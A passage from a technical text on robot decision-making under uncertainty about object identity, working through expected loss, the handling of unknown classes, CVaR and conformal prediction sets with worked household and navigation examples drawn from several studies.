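A burst can is 100 times as bad as a melted bottle here, a smaller gap than in the earlier examples, so the bottle also affects the result. Asking has a loss of 5 whatever the object is, because it interrupts the user. This assumes the user answers correctly and nothing goes wrong while the robot waits.

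The robot multiplies each loss by the probability of its class and adds up the row:

R(a) = Σ p(k) × L(a, k)

Here R(a) is the risk of action a, p(k) is the probability of class k, and L(a, k) is the loss in the matrix. Under the minimum-expected-loss rule, the robot takes the action with the lowest R(a).

### The hob example in numbers

With the robot's first estimates (80% mug, 12% bottle, 3% can, 5% unknown), the bottle adds 1.2 to the risk of using the hob and the can adds 30. The total is far above 5, so the robot should ask, whatever the value of u. If it instead looks from several more sides and sees no nozzle, its estimates become 82.8% mug, 12% bottle, 0.2% can and 5% unknown. The unknown probability stays the same because most objects outside the list have no nozzle either.

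The known classes now contribute 0.12 × 10 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 3.2, and the unknown class adds 0.05 × u.

| Treatment of the unknown class | u | Risk of placing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a mug | 0 | 3.2 | Place |
| Assume an average hazard | 60 | 6.2 | Ask |
| Assume the worst known hazard | 1,000 | 53.2 | Ask |

The camera evidence is the same in all three rows, so only the value of u determines whether the robot places the object on the hob. The decision changes at u = 36. A classifier without an unknown class would divide the 5% among the three known classes. The risk would then be 3.4 and the robot would place the object, which is almost the same result as in the first row.

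The decision also depends on the probability that the object is unknown. If that probability rises and the mug's falls by the same amount, the robot should start asking at (5 − 3.2) / 60 = 3% when u is 60, and at 0.18% when u is 1,000.

Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* that a confidence value needs to be accurate only near the point where the decision changes. If u is 0, the robot should ask once the probability of a can exceeds 0.38%. The classifier must therefore distinguish a 0.2% chance of a can from a 0.4% chance, and checking this takes roughly 10,000 test objects.

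### Declining to name the object

Chow's rule (1970) determines when a classifier should leave an object to a person. It is the minimum-expected-loss rule with a loss of 0 for a correct name, 1 for any wrong name and c for declining. The expected loss of naming the most probable class is one minus its probability, so the classifier should decline when that probability is at most 1 − c, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8 and the classifier names the object whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

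With that threshold, the object by the hob counts as a mug, because its 82.8% probability of being one is above 80%. The rule doesn't account for what else the object might be in the other 17.2% of cases. An engineer could make the rule safer by treating every mistake as equal to a burst can. Declining is then 5 / 1,000 = 0.005 times as bad as a mistake, so the threshold rises to 99.5%. But the robot would then also ask when it can't tell a mug from a ceramic bowl.

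A second problem is that a classifier without an unknown class would rescale the mug's share to 87%, and would give the same 87% if the unknown probability were 50% and the known classes kept their proportions. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that any fixed threshold on the highest known share leads to the wrong decision in some cases. If the only aim is to reject a class that was absent from training, the best rule is to compare the probability of that class with a threshold based on the costs.

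Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extended the loss matrix to cover both problems. Their rule is to decline when

r + (ε₂ − ε₃) × o > ε₁

Here r is the expected loss if the object belongs to a known class, and o is the odds that it is unknown. The losses are ε₁ for declining a known object, ε₂ for naming an unknown one and ε₃ for correctly declining an unknown one. In the hob example with u = 60, r is 3.2 / 0.95 = 3.37 and o is 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, so the left side is 3.37 + 55 × 0.053 = 6.3. This is more than 5, so the robot asks, as before.

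The formula shows that the robot needs two separate scores, one for uncertainty among the known classes and one for novelty. In a test on artificial data, Franc and colleagues required a system to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. The system misclassified 13.3% of the known inputs it accepted when it used both scores, and 15.7% when it used novelty alone. It couldn't meet the limits when it used only uncertainty among the known classes.

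Franc and colleagues concede that the costs are hard to set because they often have different units. They propose setting limits instead, like those in the test, which require neither a value for u nor the share of unknown objects. But someone still has to decide how many unknown objects the robot may accept, and that depends on how much harm those objects could do.

### Execute, ask or refuse

A recent system applies a full loss matrix to a robot's choice between acting and asking. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, studied robots that receive written instructions and use a language model to interpret them. The uncertainty concerns the instruction, which may be clear, ambiguous, impossible to carry out or unsafe. The robot is never unsure what an object is, because a text description lists the objects in the scene. Derner chose these losses:

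| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All the thresholds follow from this table. For example, if an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, executing is better than asking when 20 times the unsafe probability is less than the clear probability plus twice the unsafe probability. The robot should therefore execute only if it is more than 18/19, or 94.7%, sure that the instruction is clear. It should refuse if the unsafe probability is above 60%, and ask in between.

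CATWAY has the language model classify the instruction ten times and score its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, then combines the results into probabilities using a formula fitted on 432 household instructions. On 441 other household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 when the prompt gave the model the loss matrix and asked it to choose, and 0.83 when the prompt only asked for an action. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions with any of the six model set-ups, but several simpler methods also executed none. It also asked questions more often and executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt. In new settings, it did no better than two simpler rules fitted on the same data.

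Three of Derner's findings carry over to object identity. The first is that probabilities and losses should stay separate, so that an owner with small children can raise the loss assigned to a burst can without retraining the classifier. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026), which covers robots that explore hazardous places, keeps a similar separation. Its planner can give small risks extra weight when it ranks paths, but it uses the original probabilities to update its beliefs about hazards.

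Second, a question is worth asking when the loss from asking it, plus the expected loss of the decision made after the answer, is lower than the expected loss of acting or refusing at once. The flat loss of 5 for asking in the hob example therefore assumes that the answer removes all the risk. If the user wrongly said "mug" for one can in ten, the remaining risk from cans would be 0.002 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.2, and the total expected loss from asking would be 5.2.

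Third, simple votes give poor probabilities. The language models gave the same answer all ten times for 74% to 98% of the instructions used for fitting, depending on the set-up. A vote of ten to zero leaves no probability for the other answers, so engineers add a small constant to every count. In two set-ups, the fitted constant was so large that a version relying on votes alone never executed a clear instruction. The constant could also determine the action when a robot classifies an object as a mug in all ten camera frames and there are four possible classes. Adding 0.5 to each count gives the can a probability of 0.5 / 12 = 4.2%, and the robot asks, whereas adding 0.01 gives it 0.1%, and the robot places the object.

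The evidence from CATWAY has clear limits when applied to a robot by a hob. Derner tested decisions about text without running them on a robot, and used scripted replies for the person. The four conditions also cover every instruction by definition, so the system has no equivalent of the unknown class.

### What loss to give the unknown class

Engineers can choose u in several ways, and each needs different evidence. Suppose an engineer collects 50 household products outside the robot's classes and finds that 3 would burst on the hob, with a loss of 1,000 each, while the other 47 would do no harm. The average loss is 60.

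The case for using the average is strong when the probabilities are known. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet three consistency conditions acts as if minimising an expected loss. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reports that this principle is widely accepted when the probabilities are known and more disputed when they are not given. A robot that uses the average also asks fewer questions. If the collected products are like the novel objects in the home, a robot using u = 60 will have the lowest total loss over many decisions.

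That condition is the weak point, because the engineer collected products that are easy to find, and the object on the worktop may be a camping-gas cartridge from the garage. Many developers will skip the sample and average the losses over the known classes. This assumes that novel objects resemble known ones, and the result depends on how the classes are weighted. Weighting them by their current probabilities gives u = 3.4, and the robot places the object. Weighting the three classes equally gives u = (0 + 10 + 1,000) / 3 ≈ 337, and the robot asks.

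Another defect of the equal-weight average is that it depends on how finely the classes are divided. Denœux illustrates this with an investment decision that changes when someone splits one economic scenario into two identical ones. In the hob example, replacing "mug" with "red mug" and "other mug" lowers the average from 337 to 253, although nothing about unknown objects has changed. Philippe Smets's method for making decisions in his transferable belief model, which divides uncommitted belief equally among the classes it could refer to, has the same problem.

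An engineer who distrusts averages can set u to the worst known hazard, 1,000. This needs no sample and treats a lack of information as a reason for caution, but it can stop all work. The earlier novelty detector flags 90% of novel objects and 5% of known ones. In a home where 5% of objects are novel, an object it doesn't flag still has a 0.55% chance of being novel. At u = 1,000 this adds 5.5 to the risk, so the robot would ask about every object it handled near the hob, including plain mugs.

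The worst known hazard isn't an upper bound either, because it is only the worst one the developers thought of. A box of fireworks could do far more damage than an aerosol can. If its loss is 5,000 and the probability that the object is unknown is only 0.1%, the risk of placing is 3.2 + 5 = 8.2, and the robot should ask. With u = 1,000, the risk comes to 4.2, and the robot would place the box on the hob.

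A high quantile of the losses in the sample lies between the average and the worst case. The 95th percentile of the losses is 1,000 if 3 of the 50 products are dangerous but 0 if only 2 are, so a single product can change u from its highest value to its lowest. Quantiles work better when losses rise gradually, as they might with the weight of a falling object.

Mixing the best and worst cases avoids such jumps. The Hurwicz criterion sets u to α × 1,000 + (1 − α) × 0, where α is a pessimism index from 0 to 1. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed that, under four conditions, a choice made in complete ignorance should depend only on the best and worst outcomes. Denœux considers this a strong argument for the criterion. The criterion doesn't help much at the hob, because the robot asks whenever α is above 0.036 and nobody can say why α should be 0.03 rather than 0.05.

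The engineer can also keep a range of probabilities and use the one that gives the highest risk. With 3 bursting products out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true share among such products is about 1.3% to 16.5%. That puts u between 13 and 165, and the risk of placing the object between 3.8 and 11.5. The robot uses 11.5 and asks. Unlike the risk based on the worst known hazard, this figure falls as evidence accumulates. If the engineer tested 1,000 products and 10 burst, the range would be about 0.5% to 1.8%, the highest risk would be 4.1, and the robot could place the object.

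A range of this kind is the most defensible choice when developers can collect a sample, because the robot's caution increases with what they don't know. The range still depends on how they chose the products, because it accounts only for random sampling error. Without a sample, assuming the worst known hazard is safer than guessing the average, though the developers should expect many questions. A related approach prepares for every label the robot can't rule out instead of averaging over labels.

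### Counting the worst outcomes

Expected loss can hide a small chance of disaster among many harmless outcomes. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Judging every action by its worst possible outcome is no better, because a car that had to rule out any chance of a crash could never drive. In the hob example, this rule would forbid placing anything with even a 0.2% chance of being a can.

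Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the two. It is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The definition starts from the value at risk, which is the smallest loss that the outcome exceeds with a probability of at most t:

VaR(t) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ t }

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR(t) dt, for t from 0 to α

Z is the uncertain loss, and α is the chosen share. With a few separate outcomes, the engineer can sort them from worst to best and take probability from the top of the list until it adds up to α, instead of computing an integral.

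For the hob with u = 60, the worst outcome is a can, with a probability of 0.2% and a loss of 1,000. The unknown class is next, with a probability of 5% and a loss of 60, and 4.8 of those percentage points are needed to make up the worst 5% of outcomes. The average loss over that worst 5% is (0.002 × 1,000 + 0.048 × 60) / 0.05 = 97.6. With u = 1,000, the can and the unknown class have a combined probability of 5.2%, so every outcome in the worst 5% has a loss of 1,000, and the average is also 1,000.

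| Measure | Unknown counted as mug | u = 60 | u = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 3.2 | 6.2 | 53.2 |
| Value at risk, 5% | 10 | 60 | 1,000 |
| CVaR, 5% | 49.6 | 97.6 | 1,000 |
| Worst outcome | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Asking always has a loss of 5, so its CVaR is also 5. A robot that minimises CVaR therefore asks in all three columns, even when it counts the unknown object as a mug. It would ask about any object with more than a 2.5% chance of being a plastic bottle, because a 2.5% chance is enough to bring the CVaR to 5. If an engineer changes the risk measure without changing the losses, the robot may ask constantly.

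The figure of 97.6 also assumes that every unknown object causes the average loss of 60, when each one in the sample causes a loss of either 0 or 1,000. Expected loss is the same either way, but using the real spread raises the CVaR from 97.6 to 109 for the worst 5% of outcomes and from 248 to 505 for the worst 1%. Engineers should therefore use the full spread of possible losses in the calculation, not the average.

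The formula for CVaR is well understood, but few people have tested it on class probabilities, so there is little direct evidence about using it when an object's identity is uncertain. *CRA* (2026), on robots that navigate by camera, notes that risk-aware methods, including those based on CVaR, usually take the safety requirement as given, for example as a fixed distance. These methods mostly address uncertainty about positions, motion and measurements.

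### Conditions for a sensible measure

To choose among such measures in a principled way, Majumdar and Pavone adapted an approach from finance. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit large enough to cover the costs, expressed in money, that a robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk. They argue that any sensible way of setting the deposit should satisfy six axioms.

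| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one action costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high |
| Translation invariance | A fixed extra cost raises the risk by that amount |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | The risk of two tasks together is no more than the sum of their separate risks |
| Comonotone additivity | If the costs of two tasks rise and fall together, their risks add up exactly |
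| Law invariance | Tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs have the same risk |

Two popular measures don't meet all the axioms. One adds the variance, a measure of spread, to the average cost. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely outcomes, in which one controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never costs more than the second, but its average plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second. The robot would therefore choose the second because its costs vary less, which violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone list this measure as meeting only the last axiom, but it also meets translation invariance, because a fixed extra cost raises the average by that amount and doesn't change the variance.

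Value at risk violates subadditivity, meaning that the combined risk of two actions can exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose each of two independent placements has a 4% chance of a burst can, which carries a loss of 1,000. At the 5% level, each placement has a value at risk of 0, but the chance of at least one burst is 7.8%, so the value at risk of both together is 1,000. Value at risk also ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. In the hob example with u = 1,000, lowering the unknown probability from 5% to 4.7% cuts the value at risk from 1,000 to 10, while the CVaR only falls to 980. The same criticism applies to a chance constraint, a common rule in robot planning that limits the probability of exceeding some loss. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for outcomes that range from a melted bottle to an explosion.

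Expected loss, CVaR and the worst outcome all meet the six axioms, as does any weighted mix of CVaRs at different levels. For u = 60, the first three give 6.2, 97.6 and 1,000, so the axioms exclude some bad measures but don't determine how cautious the robot should be. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the right level from how people judge risk in the same setting. They also doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense for low-level control, where a robot can't carry out the parts of a movement separately.

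Their framework also connects CVaR to the range of probabilities described above. Any measure that meets the first four axioms equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For the 5% CVaR, the set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 20 times as probable as the robot estimates. The can's probability may then rise from 0.2% to 4%, with the other 96% going to the unknown class. The expected loss is then 0.04 × 1,000 + 0.96 × 60, which is again 97.6. CVaR therefore protects the robot against errors in its class probabilities, but not against a wrong value of u.

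CVaR can also lead to inconsistent choices when the robot decides in stages. Suppose the robot can look once more before placing an object, and the look has two equally likely results. After one, placing the object is certain to cause a loss of 4. After the other, placing it has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 10 and otherwise causes no loss. The 5% CVaR is 4 in both cases, so the robot would place the object after either result. Before the look, however, the CVaR is (0.01 × 10 + 0.04 × 4) / 0.05 = 5.2, which is more than the loss assigned to asking, so the robot would ask immediately.

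Majumdar and Pavone recommend computing the risk backwards, one step at a time. The robot first calculates the CVaR after each possible result, which is 4 in both cases, and then takes the CVaR of those two values, which is also 4, so the decisions now agree. They admit that the combined figure is harder to interpret, because it is no longer the average of the worst 5% of final outcomes.

### When the probabilities are unknown

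All these measures require probabilities. The bottle's 12% can come from a calibrated classifier, but u covers objects nobody has listed, so in Varshney's terms it is mostly uncertainty rather than risk. A robot that reports "6.2" combines the two in one number. Reporting 3.2 from the known classes plus between 0.6 and 8.3 from the unknown class would be more informative, because a person could then see how much of the total depends on a small sample.

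Varshney also warns that averages describe many cases, while a system in use may meet only a few. An online service that chooses news stories can make up for a bad choice with millions of others. A household robot may meet ten unidentified objects near a hob in a year, and if one bursts, the harm can outweigh everything the robot saved by not asking.

For uncertainty of this kind, Varshney suggests adapting safety margins from mechanical engineering. The engineer considers every plausible value of the unknown quantity and compares each action with the best one for that value. The engineer then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. If u could be anything from 0 to 1,000, placing the object could be up to 53.2 − 5 = 48.2 worse than asking, while asking could be at most 5 − 3.2 = 1.8 worse than placing, so the robot should ask. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret,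 and Denœux describes a flaw in it. In his investment example, adding an option that the rule would not choose changes which of the other options it ranks first.

Another of Varshney's strategies is to remove the hazard, as airship builders did when they stopped using hydrogen. A warming plate that can't get hotter than 45 °C would stay below the 50 °C limit on aerosol labels. The loss for a can would fall from 1,000 to almost nothing, and many unknown objects would also be safe to warm, even if the robot mistook them for mugs.

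## Planning for every label that cannot be ruled out

An expected loss depends on every class probability and every entry in the loss matrix, and any of them may be wrong. A robot can instead list the labels it can't rule out and choose an action that is safe for all of them. Statisticians call such a list a prediction set. Conformal prediction builds prediction sets that contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, including a badly calibrated one.

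### Building a prediction set

The method needs calibration cases, which are labelled examples the classifier did not see in training. The steps below use 19 photographs and a target of 90%.

1. The engineer runs each photograph through the classifier and records an error score, usually one minus the probability given to the true label. If the classifier gives a mug a probability of 0.88 of being a mug, the score is 0.12.
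2. The engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The engineer takes the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of cases and α is the acceptable error rate. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score might be 0.93. This is the threshold, or quantile.
4. For a new object, the robot keeps every label whose error score would be at most 0.93, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.07.

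The guarantee comes from ranking the new object's score among those of the 19 calibration objects. If all 20 objects come from the same source in no particular order, the new object's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It is among the lowest 18 with a probability of 18/20, or 90%, and in those cases the set contains the true label.

The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would make no statistical difference. Calibration photographs from a bright showroom and new objects in a dim kitchen don't meet this condition. The 90% is also an average over many objects and many possible batches of calibration photographs, so it isn't the chance that the set for one particular object contains the correct label.

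A usable threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*).

| Target | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

With 19 photographs and a target of 99%, the formula sets the threshold at the 20th-lowest score. There are only 19 scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every label. Even with 99 photographs, the threshold for 99% is the highest score, which a single blurred picture can determine.

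### From labels to a clearance

The robot can keep the largest clearance that any label in the prediction set requires. The clearances below come from a wheeled robot test in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025). The probabilities are illustrative values for one cell of a semantic map.

| Label | Probability | Clearance | Cut-off 0.07 | Cut-off 0.04 |
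|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.72 | 1 m | In the set | In the set |
| Car | 0.15 | 1.25 m | In the set | In the set |
| Motorcycle | 0.08 | 1 m | In the set | In the set |
| Person | 0.05 | 1.5 m | Left out | In the set |
| Clearance used | | | 1.25 m | 1.5 m |

A robot that trusted the most probable label would pass at 1 metre. The cut-off of 0.07 comes from the 19 photographs at 90%. At 95%, the threshold is the 19th score. If that score is 0.96, the cut-off falls to 0.04, so "person" enters the set and the robot keeps 1.5 metres away.

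Once a label is in the set, its probability no longer matters, so a 5% chance of a person has the same effect as a 95% chance. A label just below the cut-off has no effect, however dangerous the object would be. In the hob example, both cut-offs leave out the aerosol can because its probability was only 0.2%, although it contributed 2 of the 3.2 points of expected loss from the known classes. The method controls how often the set misses the true label, but does not account for how much harm each miss could do. An engineer who uses it for a rare and serious hazard needs a very high target or a separate rule for that class.

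### One guarantee for a whole journey

A map has thousands of cells, and the robot updates them as it moves. If the set for each cell were right 99% of the time, a map with 1,000 cells would still have about 10 wrong sets at any moment. Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid this by treating a whole environment as one calibration case. Its error score is the worst error anywhere in it:

s = max (1 − p(true label))

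The maximum is taken over every path, every moment and every cell the robot has observed. If a person behind a tree gets a probability of only 0.06 at one moment, the score for that environment is at least 0.94, however accurate the rest of the map is. A threshold above an environment's score gives correct sets for all observed cells throughout the journey.

The planner assigns each cell the largest clearance required by any label in its set, plus the width of a cell, and searches for a route that keeps all these clearances. If it finds none, the robot explores by moving towards a cell with several possible labels, keeping the same clearances, and tries again once a better view has ruled some of the labels out. If exploring doesn't help, Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest lowering the target until a route exists. This accepts more risk to finish the task, so a robot near people would do better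 to stop or ask.

The researchers calibrated the planner in 50 simulated outdoor environments and tested it in 61 others. Each environment contained a car, a truck, a person and nine trees, and the robot had to stay at least 4 metres from the person but only 0.5 metres from a tree. One comparison planner used the most probable label in each cell. Another treated the map's raw probabilities as accurate and added labels to a set until their combined probability reached the target.

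| Planner | Target | All sets correct | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Sets from raw probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
| Most probable label | None | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

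The conformal sets came close to each target, while the raw probabilities fell far short. Missions succeeded more often than the sets were correct because a wrong set does harm only if the robot passes near that cell and the true class needs more room than the labels in the set. At 95%, the two kinds of set differ by about three missions, but at 90% the gap is 20 percentage points. The comparison planners failed mostly on partly hidden objects. In one case, both planners labelled a person behind trees as "tree", while the conformal set contained "tree", "human" and "free space".

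At 90%, the conformal paths were on average 47% longer than those based on the most probable label, and exploration made up 19% of the distance.

Sundarsingh and colleagues then changed the test environments without recalibrating. They placed between one and ten trees at random and simulated dusk and dawn instead of midday. At a 90% target, the share of environments with correct sets fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, and the share of safe missions fell from 96.7% to 93.4%. The trees had a larger effect than the change in light. The mission rate stayed above 90%, but the guarantee no longer applied, because the environments weren't exchangeable with those used for calibration.

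The real robot drove among people, motorcycles, cars and a tree, still using the threshold from simulation. Its path was 24.38 metres long at a target of 90%, 24.92 metres at 95% and 25.78 metres at 99%, so the strictest setting lengthened the path by less than 6% compared with the 90% target. Extra caution can therefore add little to the path where there is room to go around, but these runs don't measure how often the robot kept its distance.

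Fifty environments are also too few for a 99% target. Sundarsingh and colleagues use a stricter form of the guarantee, one that should hold for 90% of possible calibration batches. By their formula, 50 environments support a target of at most 95.5%, and a 99% target would take about 230. Each of those environments needs a correct label for every cell.

The guarantee also requires the worst error to cover all possible paths, but the researchers sampled ten per environment. When they sampled 20, the average path grew to 76.7 metres and every test mission succeeded. The guarantee covers only cells for which the sensor has returned a measurement. A clear glass that the depth sensor doesn't register counts as free space, whatever the target.

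### Adjusting the threshold during use

A robot that moves from a bedroom to a kitchen soon encounters conditions that its calibration data doesn't cover. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that recalibrates and learns new classes as it goes. The system starts with an empty list of hazards, called a safety dictionary.

For each map cell, the system stores image features from a vision-language model. The error score for a label is the distance between those features and the features of the label's text. A cell's prediction set contains every label in the dictionary within a threshold distance, and the robot applies the largest clearance assigned to any label in the set.

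Distances solve a problem with softmax shares, which all change whenever someone adds a label. Wang and colleagues compared their system with a version of the conformal map that used softmax scores and a fixed threshold. They measured coverage, the share of cases in which a system's sets contained the true labels. As the dictionary grew from one label to four, the softmax version's coverage fell from 100% to zero, while coverage with distances stayed at about 90%.

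The correct labels come from an expert, which can be a larger model on a remote server or a person. Some time after each step, the expert names the objects that were near the robot and states the clearance each one needs. Any new name enters the dictionary with its clearance. The robot also checks whether the expert's labels fall within its current threshold and adjusts the threshold with a rule called adaptive conformal inference:

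α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the working rate at step t, and γ is the step size. The value err(t) is 1 if the true label of any nearby cell lies beyond the threshold and 0 otherwise. The new threshold is the distance that a fraction 1 − α(t + 1) of past scores did not exceed.

Wang and colleagues used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. A success raises the working rate by 0.005, which shrinks the sets slightly. A miss lowers it by 0.045, which enlarges the sets, so one miss cancels nine successes. With a starting rate of 0.1, the average error after T steps is within 19/T of the target. After 1,000 steps, it is between 8.1% and 11.9%, even if conditions have changed.

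That result concerns old observations, because the expert's labels arrive late. For the robot's current surroundings, the bound has extra terms for how much the scene changes during the delay and how strongly successive views depend on each other. In simulation, the collision rate stayed between 10.0% and 10.9% with delays of up to 100 steps.

The rule also targets a 10% error rate, so it makes the robot less cautious after a run of successes. Forty successes in a row raise the working rate from 0.1 to 0.3, and the threshold drops to the 70th percentile of past scores. If the robot then enters a room with harder objects, its label sets are at their smallest. Misses enlarge the sets again, but only after the expert has reported those misses.

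### What different margins cost

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,195 simulated journeys through scanned homes, in which the robot had to find a series of objects. Tables, cabinets, chests of drawers, showers and television screens counted as hazards, with clearances between 0.2 and 0.5 metres. Entering a hazard's clearance counted as a semantic collision and ended the journey. The "exact expert" in the table always gave the correct label. The "detector" was Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that sometimes makes mistakes.

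| Method | Success | Semantic collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance without hazard classes | 11.3% | 25.5% |
| Most probable label only | 18.4% | 13.1% |
| Maximum margin around every detected obstacle | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| CoSMO, empty dictionary, exact expert | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| CoSMO, full dictionary from the start | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| CoSMO, empty dictionary, detector as expert | 16.5% | 10.5% |

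CoSMO had 61.6% fewer semantic collisions than plain obstacle avoidance and about a quarter fewer than the method that used only the most probable label. The uniform margin had a slightly lower semantic collision rate than CoSMO, 8.9% against 9.8%, but that difference is about 20 journeys and could easily be chance. The uniform margin also had a lower success rate, 8.7% against 13.8%, and that difference is too large to be chance. A large margin around every object blocks corridors and doorways, and many of the objects don't need it.

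Part of CoSMO's advantage may come from starting a journey with an empty dictionary. Wang and colleagues explain that this version can pass through narrow gaps early on because it doesn't yet apply margins to hazards it hasn't discovered. With the full dictionary from the start, the success rate was 10.4%, only 1.7 points above the uniform margin. The benefit of label-specific margins is therefore probably smaller than the first comparison suggests.

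The uniform margin also shows the limit of what better labels could achieve. It gives every detected obstacle the largest clearance, so wrong labels can't explain its 8.9% collision rate. These collisions probably come from obstacles that the system missed or put in the wrong place. CoSMO's safety guarantee doesn't cover them because it assumes reliable obstacle detection.

In 30 trials with a four-legged robot in two rooms, the prediction sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, while the single most probable label was right 58.1% of the time. The robot still entered the safety margin around a hazard in 5 trials, and it reached its goal in 14.

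### Objects that fit no label

A set of labels drawn from a fixed list can't contain the true label of a novel object. Sundarsingh and colleagues' simulated system has five labels: person, car, truck, tree and free space. A dog would get some combination of these, and the robot would keep the right distance from it only by luck.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, proved how much new classes lower coverage. If the target is 99% and 5% of objects belong to new classes, standard sets contain the true label between 94% and 95% of the time. Coverage falls further when the guarantee must hold for every object in an environment. If each of 40 objects in a home independently has a 2% chance of being novel, 55% of homes contain at least one novel object, and in those homes at least one set omits the true label.

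CoSMO can learn the missing label only after the expert names it. Until then, a new object may have no label within the threshold, which leaves its set of possible labels empty. The system then adds no semantic margin and only avoids touching the object. The Uber software had the same flaw in how it treated "other" objects. Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only once the true label of every nearby object is in the dictionary.

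A robot can instead give objects with empty sets the maximum margin. Wang and colleagues show that this extends the guarantee to those objects, provided the margin is large enough for any undiscovered class. Nobody can be sure that it is, for the same reason that the worst known hazard isn't an upper limit on loss.

They tried default margins of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 metres on 330 journeys. Collision rates ranged from 9.4% to 12.1% with no clear trend. In each setting, at most 2 of the 31 to 40 collisions happened before the robot had discovered the hazard. This is weak evidence that the default doesn't matter, because the expert named everything near the robot at every step, either immediately or after 50 steps, so few objects stayed unknown for long. A home robot without such an expert could keep passing the same unknown object for weeks.

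A maximum default hinders a robot more the more often it applies. When Wang and colleagues treated all 21 object classes as hazards with half-metre margins, success fell from 12.7% to 9.1%, and the share of journeys in which the robot got stuck rose from 44% to 57%. Using the default only for empty sets should hinder the robot less, but one object can be enough to block a route. A robot 40 centimetres wide has 20 centimetres to spare on each side in an 80-centimetre doorway, so an unidentified box beside the frame with a half-metre margin blocks its way. A half-metre margin is also impossible to keep around an object that a robot arm has to pick up.

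A default margin also fails when a novel object resembles a known one. If a camping-gas cartridge lies within the threshold distance of "mug", its set contains "mug", so the robot applies the margin for a mug instead of the default. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover such objects.

Xie and colleagues' method can handle these cases because it adds a "joker" to the set, which stands for all classes missing from the data. The joker can appear next to ordinary labels, as in "mug or something new". To decide when it is needed, they build on the Good-Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. The chance that the next object belongs to a new class is roughly the number of classes seen exactly once, divided by the number of objects seen. If a robot's records contain 500 labelled objects and 10 of them are the only example of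 their class, the estimate is 10/500, or 2%. Engineers can also use this to estimate how common novel objects are from records of known ones alone.

The robot can then test each object separately. It counts how many of the 10 once-seen objects look at least as familiar as the new one, adds one and divides by 501. Suppose the overall target is 99% and the engineer reserves half of the 1% error allowance for new classes. The robot may leave out the joker only if the result is at most 0.5%, so no more than one of those 10 objects can look at least as familiar as the new one.

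In tests on simulated data and photographs of faces, standard sets fell below the target when new classes were common, while sets with the joker met it. The method tends to be overcautious because it divides the error allowance among several tests. It also assumes that new classes appear in use as they did in the records, so a move to a different home invalidates the estimate. A planner that uses the largest clearance in each set also needs a clearance for the joker, and the maximum default margin is the natural choice. Neither study tested this combination.

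### Coverage of one dangerous class

Average coverage can hide failures on a dangerous class, just as the usual calibration error can. If 1% of the objects in a kitchen are aerosol cans, sets that are right for everything else and wrong for every can still have 99% coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* expresses this as a weighted sum:

average coverage = Σ p(y) × coverage(y)

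Here p(y) is how common class y is, and coverage(y) is the share of objects of that class whose sets contain the correct label.

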